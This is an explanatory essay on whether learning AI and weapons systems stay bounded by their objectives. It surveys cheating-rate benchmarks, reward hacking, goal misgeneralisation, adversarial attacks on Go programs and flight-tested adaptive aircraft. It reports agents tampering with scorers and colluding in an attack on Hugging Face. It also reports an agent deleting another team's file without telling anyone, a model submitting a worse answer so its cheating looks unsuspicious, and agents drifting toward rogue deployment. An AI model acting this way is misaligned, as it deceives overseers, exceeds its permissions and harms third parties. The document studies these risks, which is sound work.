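In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of cheating rates. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios are spread over 11 environments, and the testers repeated each variant five times. They counted an agent as cheating if it tampered with the scorer, reached a goal in a way that undermined that goal, or crossed a boundary it should have respected. One agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

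| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, although all the models faced the same scenarios. Rates also differ greatly between models from the same company. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash. So how often a system games its objective depends in large part on how its developers build and train it, not just on the fact that it learns.

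The tracker does not show which of their decisions matter, because it compares finished products that differ in many ways. Its margins of error are also wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order of the best models is uncertain. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers. A low score may also partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. Højmark and colleagues found models that identified a conflict between the grader and the user as a trap and gave the answer that would look good.

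Controlled changes to training give better evidence about causes. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small Claude model to question other models and uncover hidden bad behaviour. They first tried two schemes that scored each investigation separately, and the auditor learned to game both by manufacturing alarming findings or announcing conclusions it had not established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same target proved more robust, and they added harmless targets to keep false alarms rare. The resulting auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. Better scoring had improved the auditor's behaviour while its task stayed the same. But Rosu and Wang discovered the faults in their first two schemes only by training on them and examining the results, which is harder to do when the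 task is to find targets in a war.

A remedy that works for one model may also do little for another. OpenAI reported that rewarding a model in realistic scenarios for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction improved its behaviour on several other tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on one open model but got much weaker results on others. They suspect that their training data were not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

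The rate of cheating also depends on the conditions of use. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Some of the agents learned that the experimenters would accept any work that passed the visible tests. Of these, 33% cheated in the first round, when the shared record of teammates' work was still empty. Once agents had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

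New context was enough to change what the agents did, as with the logistics agent's note about the bridge. If a military planner used many copies of one model together, their failures would therefore be far from independent. The cheating rate could be low when agents are tested singly, then rise once the copies can read one another's work.

### When a system can reach its own score

In the boat race and the chess games, the objective stayed as people had set it. But in practice software computes the score for an objective, and a system with access to that software may be able to change the score without doing the task. Højmark and colleagues found that some of the o3 versions they studied searched for the grading program and read it in up to a third of runs on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking.

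METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, investigated an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had worked together on ways to fool or tamper with the automated scorer of a cybersecurity test. The effort grew into an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

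This is the most serious evidence against premise A, because a score that the system can manipulate no longer limits it as its designers intended. It is weaker evidence that learning machines adopt purposes of their own. According to METR, the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the scorer worked. To succeed on a test that people had set, the agents adopted a harmful sub-goal that nobody had given them. Their motive did not reduce the harm to Hugging Face, and critics of learning weapons can fairly point out that a fixed final goal did not limit the means the agents used.

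*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes an experiment in which nobody outside the system set the score. A small language model graded its own answers from 0 to 9 and was trained on those grades. All 60 runs began with the same model and prompts, but the resulting models behaved differently by the end. Some claimed to have feelings, one type produced strings of hyphenated words, and another praised its own answer as worth full marks. Zhong calls it mostly a toy project, but it supports one of the defence researchers' claims, that an external objective gives training a direction it otherwise lacks.

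Whether premise A holds therefore depends largely on whether the system has access to its scorer. A frozen policy that receives no score in service has no scorer to tamper with after training. Planning machines that use their goal function before every decision and systems that learn in the field still have one.

So far, agents that break rules have seldom hidden it well. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its task and deceived people, and five in which its actions might have fooled a user who looked more closely. In these cases, no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all.

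An agent that cheats may lower its own score to avoid detection. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A tester who looked only for improbably good results would have missed the cheating.

METR also compared the incidents on its list with rogue deployments, in which agents run without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for them. Some incidents were nearly as severe as the actions needed to set up a minimal rogue deployment. But setting up one that could survive a determined effort to shut it down appeared to be well beyond the abilities the agents had shown.

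That judgement complicates both sides' arguments. On this evidence, people could still shut the agents down, but only because the agents were not yet able to prevent it. The danger may therefore grow as models improve, even if their objectives stay the same.

### From software agents to weapons

None of these experiments involved a weapon, and their percentages do not apply to weapons. The agents had broad access to computers and worked on tasks with automated graders, and many of the tasks rewarded finding a way around defences. A missile seeker cannot search the web for a solution or edit a file that stores the state of the battle. An anti-radar weapon with a small frozen network can take far fewer actions than these agents, so it has fewer ways to meet its objective by unintended means.

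The military systems most comparable to the tested models are the general-purpose language models that armed forces already use for planning and cyber operations, which belong to the same product families. They could still cheat more or less often in military use, because the instructions, tools and tasks differ. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports the view that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about higher-stakes settings. Research cited by Højmark and colleagues found that training language models on open reward hacking increased misaligned behaviour on unfamiliar prompts, which gives this view some support. But a ministry could not use that finding to estimate how often a planning agent would misreport the results of a strike.

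Although the CoastRunners experiment is old, it is a better guide than the language-model experiments to drones and vehicles that learn in simulation. A navy that trains a boat in a simulator also relies on a score and on software that may contain exploitable quirks. If the boat learns to exploit one, the test log will record a success. After 3,000 such successes, the rule of three would give a very low upper limit on how often the boat fails the test, but that limit would not apply to how often it fails to do the job. Kouremetis could distinguish honest solutions from other passes only because auditors examined how the models had passed.

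Weapons testers could use the method of Pan and colleagues, who trained agents on one objective and scored them on another. They might score the patrol boat on the share of intruders it finds when people play the intruders and the training software has no access to the results. They would have to repeat the test whenever the developers enlarged the network or trained it for longer, because Pan and colleagues observed abrupt changes as capacity increased.

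## Experiments with systems in unfamiliar situations

An outside score would expose a patrol boat that circles the ferry, but not one that has learned to steer towards buoys, as long as vessels in the test harbour gather near them. According to premise C of the bounded-optimisation reply, a trained system also pursues its objective in new situations. Researchers test this by training a system, changing something in its surroundings and watching what it does.

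### How training chooses between behaviours

Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, but it does not build the objective into the system. If two policies score equally well in every training situation, the score cannot be used to choose between them, even if they would act very differently in other situations.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, work this out for a simplified model that starts as a mixture of fixed policies. Policy i has a share wᵢ of the mixture and an average training score rᵢ. Training changes only the shares, by adjusting a number ηᵢ for each policy, where wᵢ is proportional to e to the power ηᵢ. The adjustment is

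dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

where r̄ is the average score of the whole mixture. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that every policy with less than the best score eventually disappears. Among policies that tie for the best score, those that started with a larger share pull further ahead.

Suppose a game agent starts out running to a coin 10% of the time, running right 30% of the time and wandering the rest. The coin is always at the far right, so both kinds of running score 10, while wandering scores 2, and the average score is 5.2. Training strengthens each policy by its probability times the difference between its score and the average. That is 0.3 × 4.8 = 1.44 for running right and 0.1 × 4.8 = 0.48 for running to the coin, so training favours running right, although the designers wanted the agent to go for the coin. The formula doesn't include what either policy would do if the coin were somewhere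 else.

More accurate scoring does not remove the ambiguity about what a system has learned. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a system trained only on correct labels. It may learn to predict either the correct label or the label the engineer would give, and only a case that fools the engineer would show which it had learned.

### The coin that moved

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) contains the standard demonstration of goal misgeneralisation. The experiment used CoinRun, a computer game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earns 10 points for the coin and none for anything else, so the objective is exactly what the designers want. The software-generated levels are very varied, but in training the coin was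 always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided obstacles and enemies competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

An agent that runs through a level will touch some coins by accident, which can hide the failure. In a rerun with 100,000 training levels, *CoinRun* (2023) found that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent that ignored the coin got it in 55.50%. A tester who saw only the higher figure might have mistaken an agent that was hardly looking for coins for a mediocre coin collector.

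Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent had learned to move right or to reach the wall. They made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases in which the agent reached it, it went through and kept going right. A second part of the software, the critic, had learned during training to estimate future points. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin, so an engineer who inspected the critic would have predicted the agent's behaviour wrongly.

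Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it in the test, and more such levels helped further. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent learned to collect them anywhere.

Other games needed more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they instead varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In another game, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training but plentiful in the test, where the agent went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless.

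The original CoinRun levels varied in thousands of ways, but the coin was always at the end. Designers therefore need to know which features accompany their objective by coincidence, and they may not notice a coincidence that holds throughout their data. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) presents a method that automates part of this work by concentrating training on situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score, such as levels where the coin has been moved. This reduced goal misgeneralisation, but the method can choose only among situations that the simulator can produce.

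Agents can still behave predictably in unfamiliar situations. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of a certain shape and colour in mazes, then tested them on pairs of objects they had not faced together. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. In about 90% of the pairs held back for checking, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Agents trained first on one target and then on another kept some of their preference for the first target's features.

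Because of that persistence, a target seeker that an army retrains for a new target may still partly seek the old one. However, Brown and Young could predict much of an agent's behaviour in new mazes from its training history, which is evidence against the view that learned systems become simply unpredictable outside their training conditions. Their mazes contained two objects and no enemy, so a weapons tester could not yet rely on this way of predicting behaviour.

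### Language models under a new label or a new history

Barzdukas and colleagues built an extreme case to show how far a model's later behaviour can diverge from its success in training. They taught a small language model to imitate two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the opposite. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled A then raised the model's accuracy on them from 40% to 63%. Its accuracy on questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero, although only the labels differed. Training had merely selected Alice, who refused questions labelled B, and the model still had the knowledge to answer them.

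In another version, the tasks were labelled by year. Training on tasks labelled 2025 improved the model on those tasks, but it still did badly on tasks labelled 2026 and 2027, and further training on the 2026 tasks did not help with the 2027 ones. A weapon with this fault would pass every retest on past conditions and fail in the next ones. The researchers planted the fault deliberately, so the experiment shows that such failures are possible, but not how often they arise naturally.

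Evidence on ordinary language models is more mixed. *Technical Report* (2025) introduced a simulation in which an agent manages a share portfolio. The agent is told to pursue one aim, such as profit, but receives messages pressing it to pursue another, such as low emissions. All the models tested drifted from their instructions to some degree. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models and found almost no drift over 30 steps, except in the older GPT-4o-mini.

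Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, with its record in their context. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original aim. In another test, they changed the instructions from profit to low emissions after 15 steps. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit.

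Newer models have replaced all of these, so the individual results are dated. The method is still useful for testing military planning agents, which may inherit another agent's log or receive a new order halfway through a task. A test that starts each agent with an empty record would miss both situations.

### Robots that grasp the wrong object

The CoinRun failure also occurs in robots that take written instructions. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) trained a simulated arm to pick up a named object from among five. During training, each object appeared in only three of five areas of the table. The arm succeeded in 44% of tests with familiar combinations of object and area but in none with new combinations, although training had included every object and every area. It still grasped something in 31% of the tests with new combinations. In failed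 attempts across their experiments, the researchers saw mostly smooth, confident movements towards seemingly arbitrary places.

More varied training data did not solve this problem. When Emukpere and colleagues placed the objects anywhere on the table in both training and testing, the same model succeeded only 2% of the time, even after 100,000 demonstrations. A larger model succeeded 6% of the time. Random placement removed the shortcut, but the models still did not learn the intended skill.

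Other studies found similar behaviour. According to *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025), some robots grasp almost unconditionally, even when the requested object is absent. *Leap-VLA* (2026) describes a robot that coped with reworded instructions but, when given a different task in a familiar scene, usually did the task it had trained on instead. The extent of the problem varied by task in *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), which tested four robot policies with a wrong noun in the instruction. On several groups of tasks, two of the policies carried out the original task almost as often as with the correct noun, but on another group the wrong noun had a larger effect.

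A robot arm that picks up the wrong tin does little harm, but a drone with the same fault might fly well and fire accurately at whatever stood where targets usually stood in training. Langosco and colleagues consider this kind of failure potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because the system skilfully pursues the wrong goal.

### When an opponent creates the situation

In CoinRun, the experimenters moved the coin once. But an enemy can search for the change that does the most damage, as researchers did with programs that play the board game Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by playing against itself. They trained an adversary program in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access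 to its parameters.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search ahead. The researchers blocked this tactic with a hand-written rule and repeated the attack. The second adversary got KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then captured it. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% even when KataGo used ten million steps of search before each move.

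The adversary lost to amateurs and beat KataGo only by steering the game into positions that KataGo misjudged. Human experts learned the trick and, without a computer's help, used it to beat several superhuman Go programs.

KataGo's goal had not changed, so this was a failure of skill. But it is strong evidence against trusting a system for its good average record when it faces an enemy. It also weakens Hua's case for machine decisions, which rested mainly on a self-taught Go program. An enemy that captured a drone could mount the same kind of attack by running the drone's software repeatedly to find a weakness.

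Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- *Training on known attacks.* KataGo's developers added positions from the ring attack to its training, after which the original adversary never won. Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further, with 8% of the computing power used for the defence, and it won 92% of games with a slight variation. Another adversary found an unrelated trick that won 91%.
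- *Repeated attack and defence.* Over nine rounds, the researchers trained a new attacker and then a defender against it. The final defender beat nearly all the earlier attackers, but a fresh one won 81% of games after training with less than 5% of the defender's computing power.
- *A different type of network.* The researchers replaced KataGo's network with one of another design, and it lost to ring attacks as well.

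The defences did make attacks harder. The final defender was less vulnerable when it searched further ahead, though one attacker still won 42% of games when the defender's search was set very high. Results for language models are more encouraging. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that training attackers and defenders against each other steadily improved the defenders' resistance to attacks kept out of training. However, this test was easier than the one the Go defences failed, in which the attacker trained against the finished defender.

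### Training that carried over

Learned systems can also perform well outside the simulator that trained them. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a small drone that learned to race mainly in simulation. A simulator never matches reality exactly, so the researchers flew the real drone around the track, measured the errors in its position estimates and in the simulated physics, and trained it further in a corrected simulator. Swift then won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, using only its onboard sensors and computer.

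Swift's success was narrow, however, because the researchers had gathered their corrections on the track where it raced. Kaufmann and colleagues note that Swift could fail if the lighting changed the track's appearance, and that it had not learned to recover from a crash, as human pilots can. It also had no information about its opponent, and four of its ten defeats came from colliding with the other drone.

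In later work under a wider range of conditions, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (*MonoRace*, 2026) varied the simulated drone's physical properties during training, many of them by 40% or 50%, so that the controller could not depend on exact values. Using one camera and no external tracking, their drone won a knockout tournament against three human world champions in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. On its fastest lap, the measured forces and motor speeds at times differed from the standard model by more than 30%, but the drone still flew stably.

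The simulator predicted real lap times well but crashes less well, because it did not accurately model errors in the camera-based position estimates. Weapons testers who rely on simulation face the same difficulty, since failures may come from whatever the simulator leaves out. The results of the drone races also varied. In *On Your Own* (2025), which tested an autonomous drone in an arena without tracking equipment, the human pilot won, with a best lap of 5.04 seconds against the drone's 5.60.

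In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues addressed the collisions by varying the opponents. They trained drones in simulated four-drone races against earlier versions of themselves and against policies trained by other methods. The finished policy then raced a Swiss national champion without further training. It completed all five duels, while the champion completed an average of 53% of the distance before crashing out. An external motion-capture system supplied the drones' positions, so these races did not test whether the drones could see one another.

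Training against varied opponents made the drones better at racing unfamiliar ones. Four copies of a policy that had trained alone collided at the first gate 85% of the time. Drones that had trained together avoided one another almost perfectly, but when each of their policies raced copies of itself, it completed only about 60% of the distance because it had learned the habits of particular partners. Policies trained against varied opponents completed about 90% of the distance with four drones, and this fell gradually to 56% with eight, twice the number they had trained with.

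These results contradict the claim that learned systems always fail in new conditions. They also show that success required designers to foresee the kind of change, whether in physics or in opponents, and build it into the training. The human pilots were trying to win races, so they did not look for patterns on a gate that would make the drone crash.

### Systems that go on learning

*A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (2023) measured how continued learning affected systems from a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Earlier learning helped with later tasks to the required degree in 13 of 18 configurations, but only 3 met the standard for maintaining performance on old tasks.

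A network can lose its ability to learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on long series of tasks and found that standard methods gradually learned less well, until they did no better than a shallow network, which has far fewer layers. A weapon updated this way for months might lose both its original skills and the ability to learn new ones.

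Agents with frozen parameters show similar effects when they rewrite their own instructions and memory. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, gave such agents series of tasks that changed without warning. On average, all three methods tested improved final performance, by 1.4 to 3.7 percentage points. But in one series, the agent first had to ask users for missing details and later received complete requests. With a method that rewrites the agent's instructions, its success at the first kind of task rose by 15.5 points, then fell by 13 as it adapted to the second.

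An agent can also lose its safeguards without anyone attacking it. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent save strategies from ordinary programming tasks over three rounds. The agent refused 99.4% of harmful requests beforehand, but 54.4% with these strategies in its context. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that agents learning solely from harmless tasks became easier to misuse early on, and that none returned to its initial level of safety.

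Outsiders can also manipulate a system directly if it learns from them. When Shao and colleagues tested agents that looked for new tools on the internet, the agents failed to reject malicious ones nearly 93% of the time. The researchers also gave leading models records of past actions and the feedback on them. In more than 60% of cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro repeated whatever had brought good feedback, even against the interests of the people they served. In one scenario, an agent offered refunds that customers had not requested. An enemy who could influence the feedback might exploit the same tendency in a military agent without access to its software.

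Continued learning is most useful when the machine itself changes. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) simulated damage to a walking figure by halving the gear ratio of one joint, after which the figure could no longer keep its balance. The software detected the change and began to relearn, and within about two minutes of simulated time most performance measures were returning towards normal. The survey *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) describes a physical robot that adapted to new disturbances within ten minutes.

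The risk depends heavily on what the system is allowed to learn. In *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026), the robot updates its model of how its body moves without receiving any score in the field. It learns in steps a tenth of the usual size so that it forgets less. A military drone could likewise learn how a damaged propeller affects its flight while its target recogniser stays frozen. Adaptive flight controllers already do something close to this, and some have mathematical proofs of stability. Learning which vehicles to attack would be far riskier, because the drone might never receive feedback on whether it had chosen correctly. Even *Position* (2026), which argues that deployed reinforcement learning systems should keep learning, acknowledges that scores may be sparse, delayed or impossible to observe after deployment.

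Another option is for the machine to learn between uses. The humanoid survey describes a robot that scans new terrain and trains in a simulation it builds from the scan. A military version could allow time to test the updated system before it acts, though probably not during an attack.

Freezing a system's parameters and memory prevents forgetting, drift and manipulation through new data, but it does not remove faults that the system learned before testers approved it. The CoinRun agent, the robot arm and KataGo all had fixed parameters when they failed. An enemy who finds such a fault in a frozen system can use the same attack against every copy until the developers retrain it. Even after KataGo was retrained, a slight variation of the original attack still worked.

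## The record of deployed and flight-tested systems

Armed forces have used automated weapons for decades, and test pilots have flown aircraft with adaptive software since the 1960s. Accident reports and flight tests can show what happens when real weather, electrical faults and enemies create situations the designers did not plan for. But people sometimes cite these cases as evidence about learning when the software involved did not learn.

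| Case | Year | Did the software learn, and when? |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot air defence in Iraq | 2003 | No |
| X-15 research aircraft | 1967 | It adjusted a few settings in flight |
| NASA's modified F-15 | 2006 | Yes, in flight |
| X-62A test aircraft | 2022–2023 | Yes, before flight |
| US drone wingmen | 2025–2026 | Extent not publicly established |
| US Air Force target recogniser | 2021 | Yes, before the test |
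| Target recognition in Maven and in Ukraine | 2024–2026 | Yes, before use |
| Driverless taxis | 2023–2025 | Yes, before each software release |

### Friendly fire from hand-written rules

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that detects aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and launches interceptors. In 2003 its software followed programmed rules. During the invasion of Iraq that year, Patriot batteries hit, or probably hit, all nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. They also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three crew members. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, the system classified one aircraft as a radar-seeking missile and the other as a ballistic missile.

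People took part in the decision to fire. One of the aircraft was a British Tornado carrying two airmen, and the transponder that should have identified it as friendly had failed. US investigators concluded that the Patriot crew had followed its procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The board found problems beyond the one transponder. The electronic identification system had performed badly in many training exercises, and nobody had fixed it. Batteries received little information from other radars. The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach made sense for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the nine missiles flew among some 41,000 coalition flights.

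That ratio matters even if the software is very accurate. Suppose it recognises every enemy missile and mistakes only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. With 9 missiles and 41,000 flights, it would raise nine true alarms and about four false ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. In a war with as many missiles as friendly flights, only about one in 10,000 of its alarms would be false.

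The board recommended giving operators more control. Its findings also weaken the claim that weapons become uncontrollable because they learn, since people had written every rule this weapon followed. The rules were poorly matched to the conditions, and distribution shift causes the same problem in a trained recogniser.

### Control systems that adapted in flight

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive flight control system, the MH-96, which adjusted its own gains during flight. A gain determines how far the control surfaces move in response to a command or a disturbance, and an aircraft needs larger movements in thin air than in dense air. Engineers had written the rule for these adjustments, so this was learning only in a minimal sense.

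On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams died when his X-15 broke up. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after the X-15 dropped from its carrier aircraft, the motor of an experimental probe began to arc and disturbed the electrical system. Warning lights came on, and the data reaching the ground became erratic. Adams reported the lights, but ground control let the flight continue and repeatedly told him he was on course. Meanwhile, the aircraft's nose drifted to the right. Almost four minutes into the flight, Adams reported a spin.

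The aircraft came out of the spin after three turns and went into an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began to oscillate, driving the control surfaces between their limits as fast as they could move. After another 17 seconds, the aircraft started to break up.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft. Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate when its gains were close to their maximum. Adams was supposed to disengage the system when he switched to manual control, and doing so would probably have prevented the oscillation. But the adaptive system did not start the sequence of events that led to the crash. Barshi and colleagues think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it when the malfunctions became clear.

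Others put more weight on the adaptive controller. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the accident conditions in a simulation and used later theory to design an adaptive controller they describe as provably correct. The MH-96 had no comparable guarantee of stability. On this reading, engineers should prove that a system is stable before letting it adapt. NASA later borrowed from the X-15's adaptive system for its Space Launch System rocket, according to the agency's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*.

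*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) reports that, as of 2014, this was the only fatal flight accident on a crewed vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. That is encouraging, but such systems have flown far less than conventional ones, so the count alone is weak evidence of their accident rate.

In 2006, NASA let a neural network learn during flight on a modified F-15. Engineers simulated damage by locking one of the two movable tail surfaces. Pulling or pushing the stick then rolled the aircraft more than it raised or lowered the nose. The network had to restore normal handling without any input identifying the failure. It compared the aircraft's response with the desired one and adjusted its parameters up to 80 times a second to reduce the error. The engineers set it to ignore errors below a certain size so that it wouldn't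 react to every small disturbance.

*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, reports mixed results. Two pilots flew the aircraft in formation with another and rated its handling from 1 (best) to 10. In one test, the network made the aircraft respond more quickly and cut the unwanted roll by about 30%. In two others, it made the aircraft tend to rock from side to side as the pilot tried to correct it. The second pilot rated sideways control 7 in both. With the same simulated failures but without the network, the same pilot had rated fine control 4 and 3.

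Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the rocking to particular parameters. Formation flying mostly required moving the nose up and down, and during it the network had learned to use roll measurements in its pitch control. This reduced one kind of unwanted motion but distorted the roll response. Changing one parameter in the roll network would have compensated for the distortion, but the roll errors stayed below the threshold at which that network adapted, so the parameter never changed. When the engineers changed it in a mathematical model, the roll response returned to normal.

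This is evidence against treating every learned system as a black box, although the F-15's network was tiny compared with an image recogniser. The tests also produced measurements relevant to the argument that learning systems can change after testing. Without learning, the three versions of the simulated failure affected small manoeuvres almost identically, but with learning, the aircraft handled differently from one test to another, partly because of what the network had already learned. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes concluded that its behaviour was "not always consistent".

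*Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, reports that the neural network did not harm handling when nothing had failed. A safety monitor disengaged the research system a few times during aggressive flying. But engineers had to tune the system a great deal to make it work across the whole range of flight conditions, which the paper says "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure". An adaptive system is supposed to cope with faults that nobody planned for, but the engineers had to keep adjusting this one for the faults they were testing.

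The pilots were also learning, which made the network's contribution hard to isolate. One rated the locked tail 6 and 5 on the first attempt without the network, and 3 and 3 on a later flight. Bomben and colleagues suggested using guest pilots who had not practised on the milder failures.

### Agents that learned before take-off

The X-62A is a heavily modified F-16 on which the US Air Force tests experimental flight software. Under a programme of the military research agency DARPA, developers first trained agents to fight in simulated F-16s. These agents won all five simulated dogfights against human pilots. But according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), they had not yet been trained to follow safety rules needed in a real aircraft, including limits that keep a pilot from breaking it.

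DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that developers loaded their AI agents onto the X-62A aircraft in December 2022 and flew it several times over a few days. By September 2023, the X-62A had made 21 test flights, and in the last phase it fought practice dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at speeds of up to 1,200 miles per hour.

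The X-62A's machine-learning agents chose its manoeuvres, and the commandant of the test pilot school said in a video that this was the first time such agents had controlled a fighter's flight path (DefenseScoop, 2024). Sixteen years earlier, NASA's F-15 had a learning network in its controls, but it only changed how the aircraft responded to its pilot.

Two safety pilots sat in the cockpit throughout and could switch the agents off. Defense News reports that they never had to take over. The Air Force's own account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), says only that the pilots never needed the safety switch "during the dogfights". The dogfights took up two weeks of a programme that lasted about ten months.

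Even 21 flights without a takeover would be a small sample. By the rule of three, they would only show that the agents need a takeover on fewer than about one flight in seven, and the rule assumes that the software stays the same. The developers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the programme, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight. They also switched between agents and sometimes uploaded new software while the aircraft was in the air, so no single version made anywhere near 21 flights.

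The officials declined to say how often the X-62A had beaten the human pilot. DARPA's programme manager said the purpose was to show that such agents could be tested safely. The flights are good evidence for that more modest claim, since agents trained largely in simulation flew a real fighter close to another aircraft and people could still stop them.

The Air Force is testing jet drones called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which are meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. Anduril's YFQ-44A began flight tests in October 2025, and the company stressed that the aircraft flew semi-autonomously (Losey 2025, *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests*). In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed a Collaborative Combat Aircraft in flight for the first time (D'Urso 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*).

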